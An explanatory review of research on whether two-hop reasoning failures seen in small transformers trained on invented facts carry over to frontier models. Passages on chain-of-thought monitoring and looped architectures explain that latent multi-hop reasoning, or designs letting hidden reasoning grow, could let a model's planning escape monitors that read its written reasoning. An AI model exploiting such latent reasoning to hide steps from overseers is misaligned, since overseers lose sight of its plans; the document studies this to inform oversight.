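# Do reasoning failures found in small language models carry over to frontier models?

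## What the small-model experiments test, and what transfer would mean

A language model can answer two simple questions correctly and still miss the question that combines them. To find out why, researchers train small language models on invented facts or puzzles and record which combinations the models get right. The small models fail in regular ways, and papers describing these failures often draw conclusions about large commercial systems. Those conclusions need a supporting argument, because frontier models, the most capable general models at a given date, are far larger than the models in these experiments. Developers also train them on enormous amounts of ordinary text, then train them further for use, and usually let them write out their reasoning before answering.

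### One forward pass

Most of the models in question, small and large, are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small network reworks the list at each position. The model's stored facts seem to sit mostly in those small networks. The top of the stack uses the list at the last position to produce a probability for every possible next token. One run of the input through the stack is called a forward pass, and it yields one token.

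A layer can only use what the layers below it have already computed. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) states that information can therefore travel at most L steps during one pass through a model with L layers. A longer prompt gives the model more to process in parallel but does not add steps.

"Layer" is a rough unit, so *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts elementary operations that must happen one after another. Adding up n numbers, for instance, takes about log₂ n rounds, because a machine can add them in pairs. By this count, the 1-billion-parameter model in Google's Gemma 3 family has a depth of at most 4,490 operations, and the 27-billion-parameter version at most 11,662. The larger model has 27 times the parameters, but its upper bound on depth is only about 2.6 times as high. *An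 Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) uses a close variant of the measure and finds no open model that reasons in text above 17,000. Frontier models are therefore much bigger than the small ones in the experiments, but their depth has not increased nearly as much as their size.

A model can get past the limit by writing, because each token it writes becomes part of its next input. *The Specter Of Neuralese*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post, describes the model as putting an intermediate result on a scratchpad, where the text is the chain of thought, and then starting again from the bottom layer. The post guesses that a current frontier model has about 100 layers. A model that writes T tokens gets T passes through its layers in a row.

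A theoretical paper by Li, Liu and colleagues, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), shows that writing out steps lets a transformer carry out long serial computations that its fixed stack of layers could not otherwise do. According to *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), a one-layer transformer that has to follow k links in a chain must write a number of tokens proportional to k.

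These proofs say less about real models than they may seem to. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves that chaining L functions is exponentially harder for a transformer with L layers than for one with L+1. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) spells out when the impossibility applies, for a model with H attention heads of dimension d, numerical precision p and a prompt of n tokens:

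H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

With two layers and a prompt of a million tokens, the right-hand side is about 1.06. For a modest model with 12 heads of dimension 64, the left-hand side is already 768 before multiplying by the precision. So the theorem describes how difficulty grows as inputs become astronomically long, and it does not rule out a real model with dozens of layers taking two steps in a row. If such a model fails at two steps, something else must be the cause.

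### Russ, Hay and Showing

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught models invented facts about fictional couples. One example pairs the facts that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing with the question "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" The names are odd because the experimenters wanted each to be a single token.

Answering the question takes two lookups, called hops. Hay is the bridge entity because both facts mention Hay but the question doesn't. The two facts are synthetic, meaning that Balesni and colleagues made them up. A natural fact, such as that John Lennon performed "Imagine", is one that appears in a model's ordinary training text.

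If the model can write before it answers, it can first write that Russ is married to Hay. Hay's name is then part of the input, so the model only has to answer a one-hop question about where Hay was born. It does this in a new forward pass, starting from the bottom layer.

Suppose the model has to reply with the city immediately. This is implicit reasoning, and both hops have to fit into a single forward pass. The model has to work out in its lower layers that Russ's spouse is Hay, then in higher layers that Hay was born in Showing, so it matters which layer stores each fact. If the marriage is stored in layer 20 and the birthplace in layer 10, the model retrieves Hay's name only after the pass has gone through the layer that could have used it. Balesni and colleagues point out that if training spread facts evenly over the layers, the order would be right about half the time. Bad ordering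 alone would then still leave accuracy near 50%.

A model can also get the right city without making either hop. If "Russ" and "Showing" appeared close together in some training document, the model may have learned a direct association between them, which researchers call a shortcut. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) found that models succeeded at implicit combination about a third as often once the test excluded shortcuts.

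### The compositionality gap

The puzzle began with large models. Press and colleagues described it in a paper that circulated in 2022 and appeared in 2023. As Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, recount, Press's group asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The models often answered both single questions correctly and then missed the combined one. Press and colleagues called this the compositionality gap, and it is a ratio:

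gap = (both single answers right, combined answer wrong) ÷ (both single answers right)

If a model answers both parts of 80 questions correctly but misses the combined version of 32 of them, its gap is 40%. The calculation excludes questions where the model lacks one of the facts, so missing knowledge doesn't increase the gap.

According to early reports, the gap stays the same as models grow. Khandelwal and Pavlick used a wider set of tasks and found that it fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model they tested to 39% in the largest, with no improvement between the two largest models.

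The ratio only works for a model that can already recall the single facts. *Composition Collapse* (2026) built three sets of questions about fictional entities but had to leave them out of its main analysis because existing models scored 0% on the single facts. A researcher who wants to use invented facts has to teach them to the model first.

### Why train a model from scratch

Outsiders cannot tell what causes a gap measured in GPT-3, because they do not know what text the model was trained on. Balesni and colleagues note that even with access to the training text, it is notoriously hard to filter such a large collection for documents that give an answer away. Many experimenters therefore use small models, which here means transformers that they train from scratch on data they control, usually with under one billion parameters.

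Wang, Yue and colleagues' *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) is the usual reference for this design. In their main setting, they invented 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 random facts, 40,000 in all, with a made-up token for every entity and relation instead of English words. The training data contained all of these single facts, plus a random portion of the two-hop facts derived from 95% of them, about seven for each single fact. The other 5% appeared in training only as single facts.

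Wang and colleagues then ran two tests. The first used new combinations of facts that had already appeared in other combinations. Their eight-layer model got almost all of these right, but only after training about 50 times longer than it needed to fit the training data (this late jump in accuracy is known as grokking). The second test used the 5%, the facts that the model had learned singly but never seen in a multi-hop example. It is as if the training data had stated Russ's marriage and Hay's birthplace but never used either in a longer chain. Accuracy on this test stayed at zero through 2 million training steps.

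No one could have made that comparison with GPT-3, because no one could have verified which of its facts had never been combined in training. Controlling the training also lets experimenters repeat it with one thing changed. Wang and colleagues varied the share of two-hop examples, the number of entities and the model size in turn. Repeating a frontier model's training for each such question would be far too expensive.

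The drawback is that the small model is trained only on a random web of facts in no human language. A frontier model differs from it in nearly every part of the training recipe, which here means everything controllable about how a model is made: architecture, data, size and optimisation. Whether an effect found under one recipe holds under another is a question of external validity.

### Four things that might transfer

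The question of whether a finding transfers can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may be poor evidence for the others.

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) tested models of 124, 354 and 774 million parameters. At every size, they scored 93% to 94% on single facts and 1% on two-hop questions. If transfer means that the score itself carries over, a frontier model under the same conditions would also get about 1%. That is a demanding standard, since a score depends on every detail of a test. The nearest figure for a large model is the 7.6% that *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* reports for GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, when it had to combine facts without writing out steps. With written steps, GPT-4o reached 92.8%. Both the small models and GPT-4o did badly without written steps,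 but the facts and questions were different, so the 1% and 7.6% scores are hardly comparable.

A weaker form of transfer requires only that an effect has the same direction in small and frontier models. Wang and colleagues found that their model learned to combine facts faster when the training data held more two-hop facts per single fact, while adding data at a fixed ratio did not change how it generalised. A frontier model could respond to the ratio in the same way and still have entirely different scores.

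He et al. tested whether erasing a model's written steps lowers accuracy in both small transformers and larger reasoning models. The small transformers learned to multiply out long sequences of symbols by writing down each running product. They solved every length tested, but their accuracy fell to chance when the steps were erased. In open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, tested on competition mathematics, erasing the steps lowered accuracy by 0.52 to 0.82. Accuracy therefore fell in both groups, but by different amounts. The shared direction was fairly predictable, because the theory behind it covers every standard transformer, and even the largest model tested was well short of the frontier.

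A claim about the internal cause goes further than either. Wang and colleagues read off the contents of their trained model's intermediate layers and swapped internal states between runs to see whether the answer changed. They found that the lower layers retrieved the bridge entity, while the upper layers held a second copy of only the facts that had served as a second hop during training. Uncombined facts had never served as one, so training had created no pressure to store them in the upper layers. In the example, the model retrieves Hay's name by the middle layers, but the layers above hold nothing about Hay.

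If frontier models fail for this reason too, the cause has transferred, even if their scores are higher. Well-known people appear in many sentences that take two steps to understand, so a frontier model may hold the upper copy of facts about them but lack it for obscure people. It would then do well on most tests and fail where the facts are rare. Two models with the same low score may also fail for entirely different reasons.

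As a remedy, Wang and colleagues suggest letting layers share their memory, for instance by running the same layers more than once. A looped transformer does this by passing its internal state through one block of layers several times before it outputs a token, so a fact stored in the block can be used on the second pass as well as the first. The remedy transfers if it also helps a frontier model, though it may help there for some other reason, such as the extra depth.

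Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, reports that OpenAI has already used looping in part of its GPT-6 Astra model. Sheffield and colleagues quote the company's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The frontier model and the small one may therefore differ in the same feature that the small-model work identifies. Some looped designs could even avoid the layer limit, allowing hidden reasoning to grow with the length of the text. A forum post, *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument* (MBaert, 2026), describes a way of storing results that would do this by letting early rounds on one token read the output of late rounds on the previous token. OpenAI has not said how Astra handles this storage.

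### Why the answer matters

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) points out that if a model memorises combined facts separately instead of deriving them, correcting one fact leaves everything that depends on it uncorrected. For example, if Russ's spouse is Hay, someone who edits the model to change Hay's birthplace from Showing may find that it still says Russ's spouse was born in Showing.

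Transfer also matters for oversight. Companies read chains of thought to catch models planning something harmful, which works only if the planning has to appear in the text. Balesni and colleagues studied two-hop questions for this reason. If a model cannot combine even two facts without writing out its reasoning, it would have to write out a complicated scheme. But if these failures occur only in small models trained on artificial data, they are not evidence that a frontier model would have to do so, and a monitor could read all of its written reasoning and still miss the steps that mattered.

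## The case that size does not remove the failures

In the small-model experiments, the models had learned both facts that a two-hop question needed and still gave the wrong answer, so a larger model's capacity to store more facts does not address the failure. On the most pessimistic reading, they failed for two reasons that would apply to a transformer of any size. By the time the model has found the bridge entity, which links the two facts, the forward pass has already gone through the layers that hold the second fact. Next-token training also does not reward storing another copy of that fact in later layers. Wang and colleagues first made this argument in 2024, and later experiments have reproduced their main result and narrowed down its cause.

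### Memorising first, combining later

Wang and colleagues' model has the same design as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Their invented facts form a knowledge graph, in which each entity is a point and each fact is an arrow from one entity to another, labelled with one of 200 relations. A two-hop question consists of a starting entity and two relations, each a single token. For the question about Russ, these would be "Russ", "spouse" and "birthplace", and the model has to predict "Showing".

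After about 14,000 training steps, the model got over 99% of its training examples right, both single facts and combined ones. Until then, it had never got more than 9.2% of new combinations of familiar facts right. Its accuracy on new combinations jumped only after this point, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

To explain the delay, Wang and colleagues count how many facts the model has to store under two strategies. It can memorise each combined fact separately, or it can store the single facts and chain them. Suppose that A single facts appear in combinations, and that the training data holds φ combined facts for each of them. The model then has to store:

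memorising: A + φA facts

chaining: at most 2A facts

Chaining may require storing a fact twice, once for use as a first hop and once as a second. In the main setting, A is 38,000 and φ is 7.2, so memorising requires storing 311,600 facts and chaining at most 76,000. Memorising is quicker to learn, but training includes weight decay, which shrinks the model's weights and so favours the strategy that stores less. Stronger weight decay made the jump in accuracy come earlier, and so did a higher φ. At φ = 18, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data.

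By the same reasoning, a second copy of the 2,000 uncombined facts would take up storage without improving any prediction. This fits the result that accuracy on uncombined facts stayed at zero for every φ and every number of entities that Wang and colleagues tried, and also when they gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname.

### Why the model finds Hay but not Showing

Wang and colleagues looked for the two copies using the logit lens and causal tracing. A model's final step turns the top layer's numbers into token probabilities. The logit lens applies that step to a lower layer to show which token the state at that layer most resembles. In causal tracing, the experimenters change one token of a question, then insert an internal state from that run into a run of the original question.

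In the trained model, the question about Russ would go like this:

1. In the layers up to the fifth, the model looks up Russ's spouse. At layer 5, the list of numbers at the "spouse" position represents Hay.
2. At the same layer, the list at the "birthplace" position still represents only the relation "birthplace".
3. In the layers above, attention brings Hay to the "birthplace" position, and the model looks up where Hay was born.
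4. The top layer outputs "Showing".

The third step needs a copy of Hay's birthplace in the upper layers. When the model learned the birthplace as a standalone fact, the input was "Hay", "birthplace". The lower layers could look up the answer immediately, so the fact ended up there. The upper layers have no copy unless some training example used the fact as a second hop.

Wang and colleagues found that on questions about uncombined facts, layer 5 still represented the right bridge entity and the right second relation, so the model does not fail because it never finds Hay. Chance misordering, which Balesni and colleagues considered, would leave accuracy near 50%. Accuracy was instead zero, which suggests that training consistently puts single facts in the lower layers.

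Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated the experiment with an almost identical model and asked what the upper layers do learn from single facts. When the input is "Hay", "birthplace", the lower layers have already found the answer, Showing, so the upper layers only have to convert it into output. If that is all they do, a single fixed matrix should be able to imitate them. Zhang and colleagues fitted such a matrix to predict the final layer's state from the state at layer 5. The prediction was almost perfect for single facts but clearly worse for two-hop questions, because there the upper layers also had to bring in the bridge entity and reason from it.

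That measurement is only a correlation, but Zhang and colleagues also ran an intervention. They trained just the upper layers a little longer on the uncombined facts, which they fed in as internal states instead of tokens. This training included no two-hop questions, yet accuracy rose substantially on the questions that the model had always failed. The lower layers and the number of parameters stayed the same, so this is the most direct evidence that the model had failed because its upper layers lacked a usable second fact.

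### Comparison questions

If the model needs a second copy of a fact only because one lookup has to follow the other, it should be able to do two lookups in parallel without one. Wang and colleagues tested this with comparison questions, such as which of two people is older. They gave 1,000 entities values for 20 attributes and left 10% of these facts out of all the training comparisons. After long training, the same kind of transformer correctly compared even the facts that had been left out. It looked up both values in the lower layers, each at its own position, and compared them in the upper layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact.

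It is hard to blame the failure on invented data alone, because both tasks used random facts and meaningless tokens, and the model succeeded at one. The match with large models is weaker, however. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 also had trouble comparing attributes it knew. Layer order does not explain that, so large models of the time must have had at least one other difficulty.

In a harder version, the model had to work out the values of some entities from their comparisons with others. The small transformer scored 99.3% after long training. Wang and colleagues gave the same facts in a prompt to GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading models of early 2024. Neither did much better than the 33.3% expected from guessing, and Gemini's score fell when it wrote out its reasoning, mostly because it concluded that the question had no answer. Greater size was clearly not enough for the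 large models to match the small one. But the small model had trained on exactly these facts for a very long time, while the large ones read thousands of them once, so the result shows little about the effect of size under equal conditions.

### The second hop is the weak one

In Wang and colleagues' test of uncombined facts, both facts in each question were uncombined, so a wrong answer could have come from either. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, used the same kind of graph and model but added questions in which only the first fact or only the second was uncombined.

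The model learned in three stages. It first memorised its training data, then began to answer new combinations of facts that it had already seen combined in other questions. Much later, it began to answer questions whose first fact had appeared in training only on its own, as long as other training questions had used the second fact as a second hop. It never learned to answer questions whose second fact had appeared only on its own. In the example, the model would still get to Showing if the training data stated Russ's marriage only as a single fact but used Hay's birthplace as the second hop in other questions. It would fail if the training data used the marriage in other questions but stated the birthplace only as a single fact.

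This difference arises because each position in a transformer has access only to itself and to earlier positions. "Russ", "spouse" therefore produces the same internal state whether the question stops there or goes on to "birthplace", so learning the single fact about Russ's spouse also trains the first half of the two-hop question. Learning the single fact about Hay's birthplace does not train the second half in the same way, because "birthplace" follows "Hay" in that fact but follows "spouse" in the two-hop question.

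Even the success with first hops depends on the data. Ye and colleagues found that the model began to succeed as its internal states for a given bridge entity became more alike, whichever fact had led to that entity. This alignment occurred when 20% of single facts were uncombined, but not when the share was 50% or 70%, and in those cases the model failed on uncombined first hops too.

Ye and colleagues next tested what the second hop requires. They chose some facts and removed every training question that used them as a second hop, but the facts could still appear alone and as first hops. If Hay's birthplace were one of these facts, the model would still read that Hay was born in Showing and train on questions such as who is mayor of the city where Hay was born. It would never see a question that identifies Hay through somebody else and then asks for the birthplace.

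The model failed every time it needed a fact as a second hop that had never served as one in training, while its other answers were no less accurate. Ye and colleagues use the term "query-level match" for the condition that the second fact must have served as a second hop in some training question, though not necessarily the exact question being asked. Partway through training, the model was also more accurate on facts that had filled this role more often.

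Training on single facts, by contrast, was not necessary. A model trained only on two-hop questions still learned to answer new combinations of familiar facts, though it took longer. The pattern was the same with three-hop questions, where the model could handle a fact that had not been combined with others in training only if that fact came first.

Even if large models share this weakness, they may not fail everywhere. Ye and colleagues think it likely that real training text contains more chains of facts than isolated facts, and that only a minority of entities appear in isolation. They also warn that large models probably process their much richer knowledge differently, and they offer their findings as "preliminary guidance".

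### One hundred thousand invented people

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, by Karmim, Martí and colleagues, uses invented biographies in ordinary English. This answers the obvious objection that a graph of meaningless tokens is too unlike language. Each of the 100,000 invented people has a birthday, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work. Each also has one friend and one enemy, so a model can be asked for the birthday of someone's friend.

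They split these people into two groups of 50,000, with friends and enemies always in the same group. The models trained on biographies of everyone, each in five wordings, but on combined facts about the first group only. Nobody in the second group appeared in a combined fact, even as the unnamed friend in the middle. The models then trained on questions about three quarters of the first group. The researchers used the remaining quarter to test whether the skill carried over to new questions, and the second group to test whether it carried over to people who had never appeared in a combined fact.

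The basic biographies totaled 60 million tokens, and training covered 39.3 billion tokens, or about 650 passes. When the training text contained no combined facts, a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model scored 97% on single questions about both test groups and 1% on two-hop questions.

Karmim and colleagues then tried nine ways of adding text about the first group. Some additions were sentences, and others were triples, a database-like format that lists an entity, a relation and a value. A combined fact could leave the bridge entity out ("Russ's friend was born in Showing") or name it ("Russ's friend Hay was born in Showing"). Two-hop accuracy came out as follows:

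| Text added about the first group | People with combined facts in training | People without |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts as triples | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sentences, bridge left out | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Sentences, bridge named | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Triples, bridge left out | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Triples, bridge named | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Triples, both versions | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Sentences, both versions | 0.68 | 0.01 |
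| Sentences and triples, both versions | 0.76 | 0.01 |
| All of the above | 0.71 | 0.01 |

Naming the bridge entity did not help on its own, which fits the layer-order explanation. When "Hay" appears in the text, the lower layers can retrieve Hay's birthplace directly, so training does not teach the upper layers to do it.

The score of 0.76 may overstate how well the model combines facts. The added text seems to have stated the combined facts about these people outright, so the model could have memorised that Russ's friend was born in Showing and repeated it. The added text contained no three-hop facts, and three-hop accuracy never rose above 0.02, even for the first group, which supports this suspicion. Karmim and colleagues also suggest that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general rule for combining facts.

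The added text took up most of each training batch, so the models saw the second group's biographies less often and, in some conditions, forgot many of the single facts. With triples that left the bridge out, for example, accuracy on single questions about this group fell to 0.40. A low two-hop score could therefore simply reflect missing knowledge, so Karmim and colleagues also counted only the cases in which the model answered both single questions correctly. In those cases, the model's success rate on the combined question was still 0.00 in all nine conditions.

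The result does not depend on details of GPT-2 either. A version of the model rebuilt at the same size with components from Meta's newer Llama 3 design reached a two-hop accuracy of 0.78 for the first group and at most 0.02 for the second.

### What more parameters could change

Karmim and colleagues conclude from these results that "no amount of parameters supplies a missing training signal". A larger model has more room for an upper copy of Hay's birthplace, but its training does no more to produce one. The extra room might even do harm: Karmim and colleagues cite work by Xinyi Wang and colleagues (2025) in which scaling made implicit reasoning worse by favouring memorised shortcuts.

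The direct tests of size are limited, but they agree with this argument. Wang and colleagues trained larger versions of their model at three values of φ. The larger models learned in fewer steps but succeeded and failed on the same kinds of question. In the biography experiment, all three model sizes had a two-hop accuracy of 1%. However, the two larger models were tested only without added text, a condition in which even the first group scored close to the floor. These results show that size alone did not produce the skill, but they leave open whether a 774-million-parameter model that had learned from many combined facts would extend the skill to the second group.

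Ye and colleagues also tested a larger model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters. It passed through the same three stages, although its accuracy on uncombined first hops fluctuated a lot. Its internal states for each bridge entity became consistent early, while its accuracy on two-hop questions took longer to rise. They conclude that the second hop had become the main bottleneck. But they report no score for this model on uncombined second hops, the one kind of question that the smaller model never learned to answer.

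For much larger models, Karmim and colleagues rely on the gap that Press and colleagues found in GPT-3, at up to 175 billion parameters. GPT-3's undisclosed training text weakens this evidence, as does Khandelwal and Pavlick's later finding that the gap narrows as models get larger.

A newer experiment does not undercut the argument about size, but it weakens a stronger claim sometimes made with it, that a standard transformer cannot answer two-hop questions about uncombined facts at all. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) kept the eight-layer design and changed only the training data. Besides "Hay", "birthplace", their model saw every single fact with a meaningless placeholder in front, so that "birthplace" came third, as it does in a two-hop question. They added no combined examples about the uncombined facts. On a graph of 200 entities, the model answered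 two-hop questions about those facts with full accuracy.

The recipe did not work on uncombined facts when only those facts, and not the familiar ones, had the placeholder version. When Venuto and Venuto removed all two-hop examples, the model could not combine even familiar facts. On the full graph of 2,000 entities, accuracy on uncombined facts began to rise but had not reached 100% when training ended, and Venuto and Venuto could not afford to continue. They expect it would have reached 100% with more training.

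Their success is also somewhat hard to explain by layer order. The placeholder version still contains the word "Hay", so the lower layers could look up the birthplace there as before. It is unclear why this version would make the fact available in the higher layers. Venuto and Venuto hypothesize that the shared format leads the model to process familiar and uncombined facts in the same way.

Whatever the mechanism, presenting single facts in the right way can supply the missing training signal, at least on a small graph and alongside many combined examples about other people. Karmim and colleagues concluded from their nine conditions that the signal had to be a combined fact about the person in question, but none of those conditions changed how the second group's own facts appeared, apart from mixing them with other text.

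Ordinary text may provide either kind of help without anyone planning it. A newspaper profile of Russ might introduce his wife Hay in one paragraph and mention "his wife's childhood in Showing" in another. The second phrase states a combined fact without naming the bridge entity, which is the kind of example that worked best in the biography experiment. Karmim and colleagues write that it "remains an open question our synthetic setting cannot address" whether related facts that occur together in long natural texts could replace deliberate combined examples. If they can, a frontier model would lack the training signal only for facts that its training text never uses in this way.

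## The case that the failures come from the experimental setup

If ordinary text contains examples that the invented data lacked, the experiment itself may have caused a model's failure on the invented data. That failure is then weak evidence about models trained on ordinary text. The main support for this view comes from researchers who first argued nearly the opposite. In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans reported that large language models completely fail to combine facts they learned separately, and suggested that the limit might be fundamental. They then added an experiment in which a model succeeded, and in 2025 they rewrote the paper and renamed it *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*.

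### Teaching large models about invented couples

Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four models that companies had already trained on ordinary text, rather than training small models from scratch. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new data. Two were open models, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, with about 8 and 7 billion parameters. The others were OpenAI's GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini.

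The new data covered 693 triplets of a person, a spouse and the spouse's birthplace, such as Russ, Hay and Showing. Each triplet had four questions with answers:

- whom Russ is married to
- where Hay was born
- where Russ's spouse was born, answered with the city alone
- where Russ's spouse was born, answered with Hay's name first and then the city

For 450 triplets, the models trained on all four. For the other 243, they trained only on the two single questions, and the combined question served as the test. Every question came in 30 wordings, which gives:

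450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580 training examples

The 450 complete triplets were meant to teach the models to combine facts. The other 243 consist of uncombined facts, so this test is much like the one Wang and colleagues' small model failed, but in English and with far larger models.

All four models learned the single facts, and they did well on the held-back two-hop questions when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to give the city immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance, and Llama 3 got none right. Balesni and colleagues also checked the two open models for partial knowledge by measuring loss, which is high when a model gives the correct answer a low probability. If Llama 3 had given the correct cities even slightly more probability than the others, its loss on them would have been lower than its loss on the same cities shuffled between questions.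 The two losses were almost identical throughout training.

Taken alone, this result supports the view that the failures persist in larger models. But the training was lighter than in the small-model work. The models went through the data once, and the complete triplets supplied only one combined fact for every two single facts, a far lower ratio than Wang and colleagues used. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio may have put too little pressure on the models to learn to combine facts. A higher ratio might not have helped, though, since Wang and colleagues' model failed on facts it hadn't seen combined in training, whatever ratio they tried.

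### Two attempts at a repair

If facts were stored in random layers, they would be in a usable order about half the time, giving 50% accuracy. Balesni and colleagues treat this as a minimum, because a fact stored in several layers has more chances of being in a usable place. Accuracy no better than chance falls below that minimum, so random misordering can't be the only cause. It doesn't rule out the small-model explanation that training puts single facts in the lower layers.

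In their first attempted repair, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 the marriages while training only layers 0 to 12, then the birthplaces while training only layers 12 to 24, and finally two-hop questions while training all the layers. They went through the three stages twice so that the model would not forget the earlier ones. This should have stored the birthplaces above the marriages, where a second hop could use them. The loss on direct answers fell slightly but stayed close to chance, and the model still could not answer the questions.

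Zhang and colleagues had more success with a small model, perhaps because they fed its upper layers the second fact as internal states, much as the first hop would deliver it. Llama 3's upper layers instead learned Hay's birthplace from text containing the word "Hay". So they may have stored the fact in a form the model could use when it read Hay's name, but not when Hay was the result of an earlier lookup.

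For the second repair, Balesni and colleagues added a training penalty at layer 10 of 32, at the last token of a description such as "Russ's spouse". In one version, the model avoided the penalty only if its internal state at that point could be converted into "Hay" as an output. In the other, the state had to resemble the list of numbers that stands for "Hay" as an input. The model learned to do this for the triplets it trained on but not for the held-back triplets, and accuracy on two-hop questions about the held-back triplets stayed at chance. Balesni and colleagues note that the penalties covered only the first hop, and neither penalty rewarded the model for using "Hay" to look anything up.

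They suspect that the model represents the bridge entity in two ways. Learning that Russ is married to Hay trains the model to produce "Hay" as an answer, while learning that Hay was born in Showing trains it to respond to "Hay" as an input. Nothing in the fine-tuning makes the two representations match. The mismatch does no harm when the model uses a chain of thought, because it writes "Hay" as a word and then reads it back.

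### Facts in the same document or prompt

In the experiments so far, each fact had its own training document. Balesni and colleagues next put both facts about a triplet into one document, for example that Russ is married to Hay and, in the next sentence, that Hay was born in Showing. Llama 3 could then answer some of the combined questions without writing out any steps.

Related facts seldom appear next to each other in ordinary text, so they also tried putting other material in between. Remarks about the couple's height and hobbies made little difference. Facts about three other triplets lowered accuracy to about 5%, and facts about ten others lowered it to chance, although the loss remained better than chance. These figures vary a lot between runs. A reader who reran the three-triplet version with a different random seed got about 25%.

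Llama 3 also scored above zero without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the facts about Russ and Hay, shuffled among facts about ten other triplets. This ability is also fragile. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* that large models tend to guess at random when a prompt includes distracting statements. A three-layer transformer they trained on such prompts also guessed at random for a long time, then suddenly reached 100% accuracy.

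Neither success shows that a model can retrieve two facts from memory in a single forward pass. If the facts are in the prompt, attention can pick them out of the text, so the model has nothing to retrieve. If the facts appear in the same training document, "Showing" regularly follows "Russ", and Balesni and colleagues point out that the model can then take a shortcut by learning to predict one directly from the other.

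### Fictional people and real programming languages

The experiment that changed the paper's conclusion avoids both problems. Balesni and colleagues invented people and linked each one to something real. For instance, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B only on facts of this kind, then asked who created Nadia's favourite language. To answer correctly, the model had to know from its ordinary training that Martin Odersky created Scala. No document could have mentioned Nadia and Odersky together, so the model could not have memorised the answer or learned a direct association.

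The experiment used 17 sets of about 20 invented facts each, covering bridge entities from programming languages to countries. The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts. It answered about 65% of the single-hop questions about the real entities and about 20% of the two-hop questions. Even if it had combined every pair of facts it knew, its expected score on the two-hop questions would have been only about 65%, so it managed roughly a third of what was possible. Its score was still well above chance, and the fine-tuning included no two-hop examples.

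Balesni and colleagues were surprised by this and have no full explanation. They had used a different learning rate, more passes through the data and no rewordings, but preliminary tests suggested that these changes were not responsible. A natural fact may have an advantage because it appears so often in the training data, and in so many contexts. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* estimates how much information transformers of different sizes can store, and finds evidence that they must learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions directly, but only once if they write out the steps. Ordinary training gives a model many chances to learn a second time who created Scala, while a short fine-tuning run on isolated facts may give it none.

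The summary that a model can combine two facts if one of them is natural is slightly broader than the experiment supports, because in all 17 sets the invented fact was the first hop and the natural fact the second. Ye and colleagues found that small models can also learn to use a first fact that was never combined with another in training, if the second fact has served as a second hop elsewhere in training. The fact about who created Scala could easily have served as a second hop in ordinary text, so Llama 3's success may follow the same rule as the small models' successes and failures. Balesni and colleagues did not run the harder test of pairing a natural first fact with an invented second one.

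### From a curse to two warnings

The original title echoed the "reversal curse", an earlier finding that a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn "B is A". In 2024, Balesni and colleagues thought they might have found a second basic limit of this kind. They also tested nine commercial and open models on real facts. The models gave no correct direct answers in over half of the question categories, and the researchers took this as a sign that this second limit affected frontier models. They suggested that a severe limit on hidden reasoning would make AI agents easier to oversee and some forms of deception less likely.

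The 2025 version of the paper calls language models "undeniably capable" of implicit two-hop reasoning, but warns that artificial setups can make them appear to fail. For example, researchers might fine-tune a model on two isolated facts and wrongly conclude that it cannot combine any facts. The paper also warns that memorised answers or shortcuts can make a model appear to succeed.

Small models can also produce spurious failures. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* chooses dataset parameters that "trap" very small models into memorising the answer to each two-hop question separately. Those models would have done better by combining the facts, so their failure comes from the choice of data, not simply from a lack of capacity.

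Balesni and colleagues' design is strong because it holds the model constant. Llama 3 8B fails to combine two invented facts but succeeds with one invented and one natural fact, so size cannot explain the difference. The two conditions differed in how the model had learned the facts. But because the model is held constant, the design reveals little about the effect of size. It doesn't show whether a small transformer trained from scratch on ordinary text would also combine natural facts, or whether a much larger model would do better than 20%. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that newer models can combine two or even three natural facts without writing out the steps, but using natural facts brings back the risk of spurious success.

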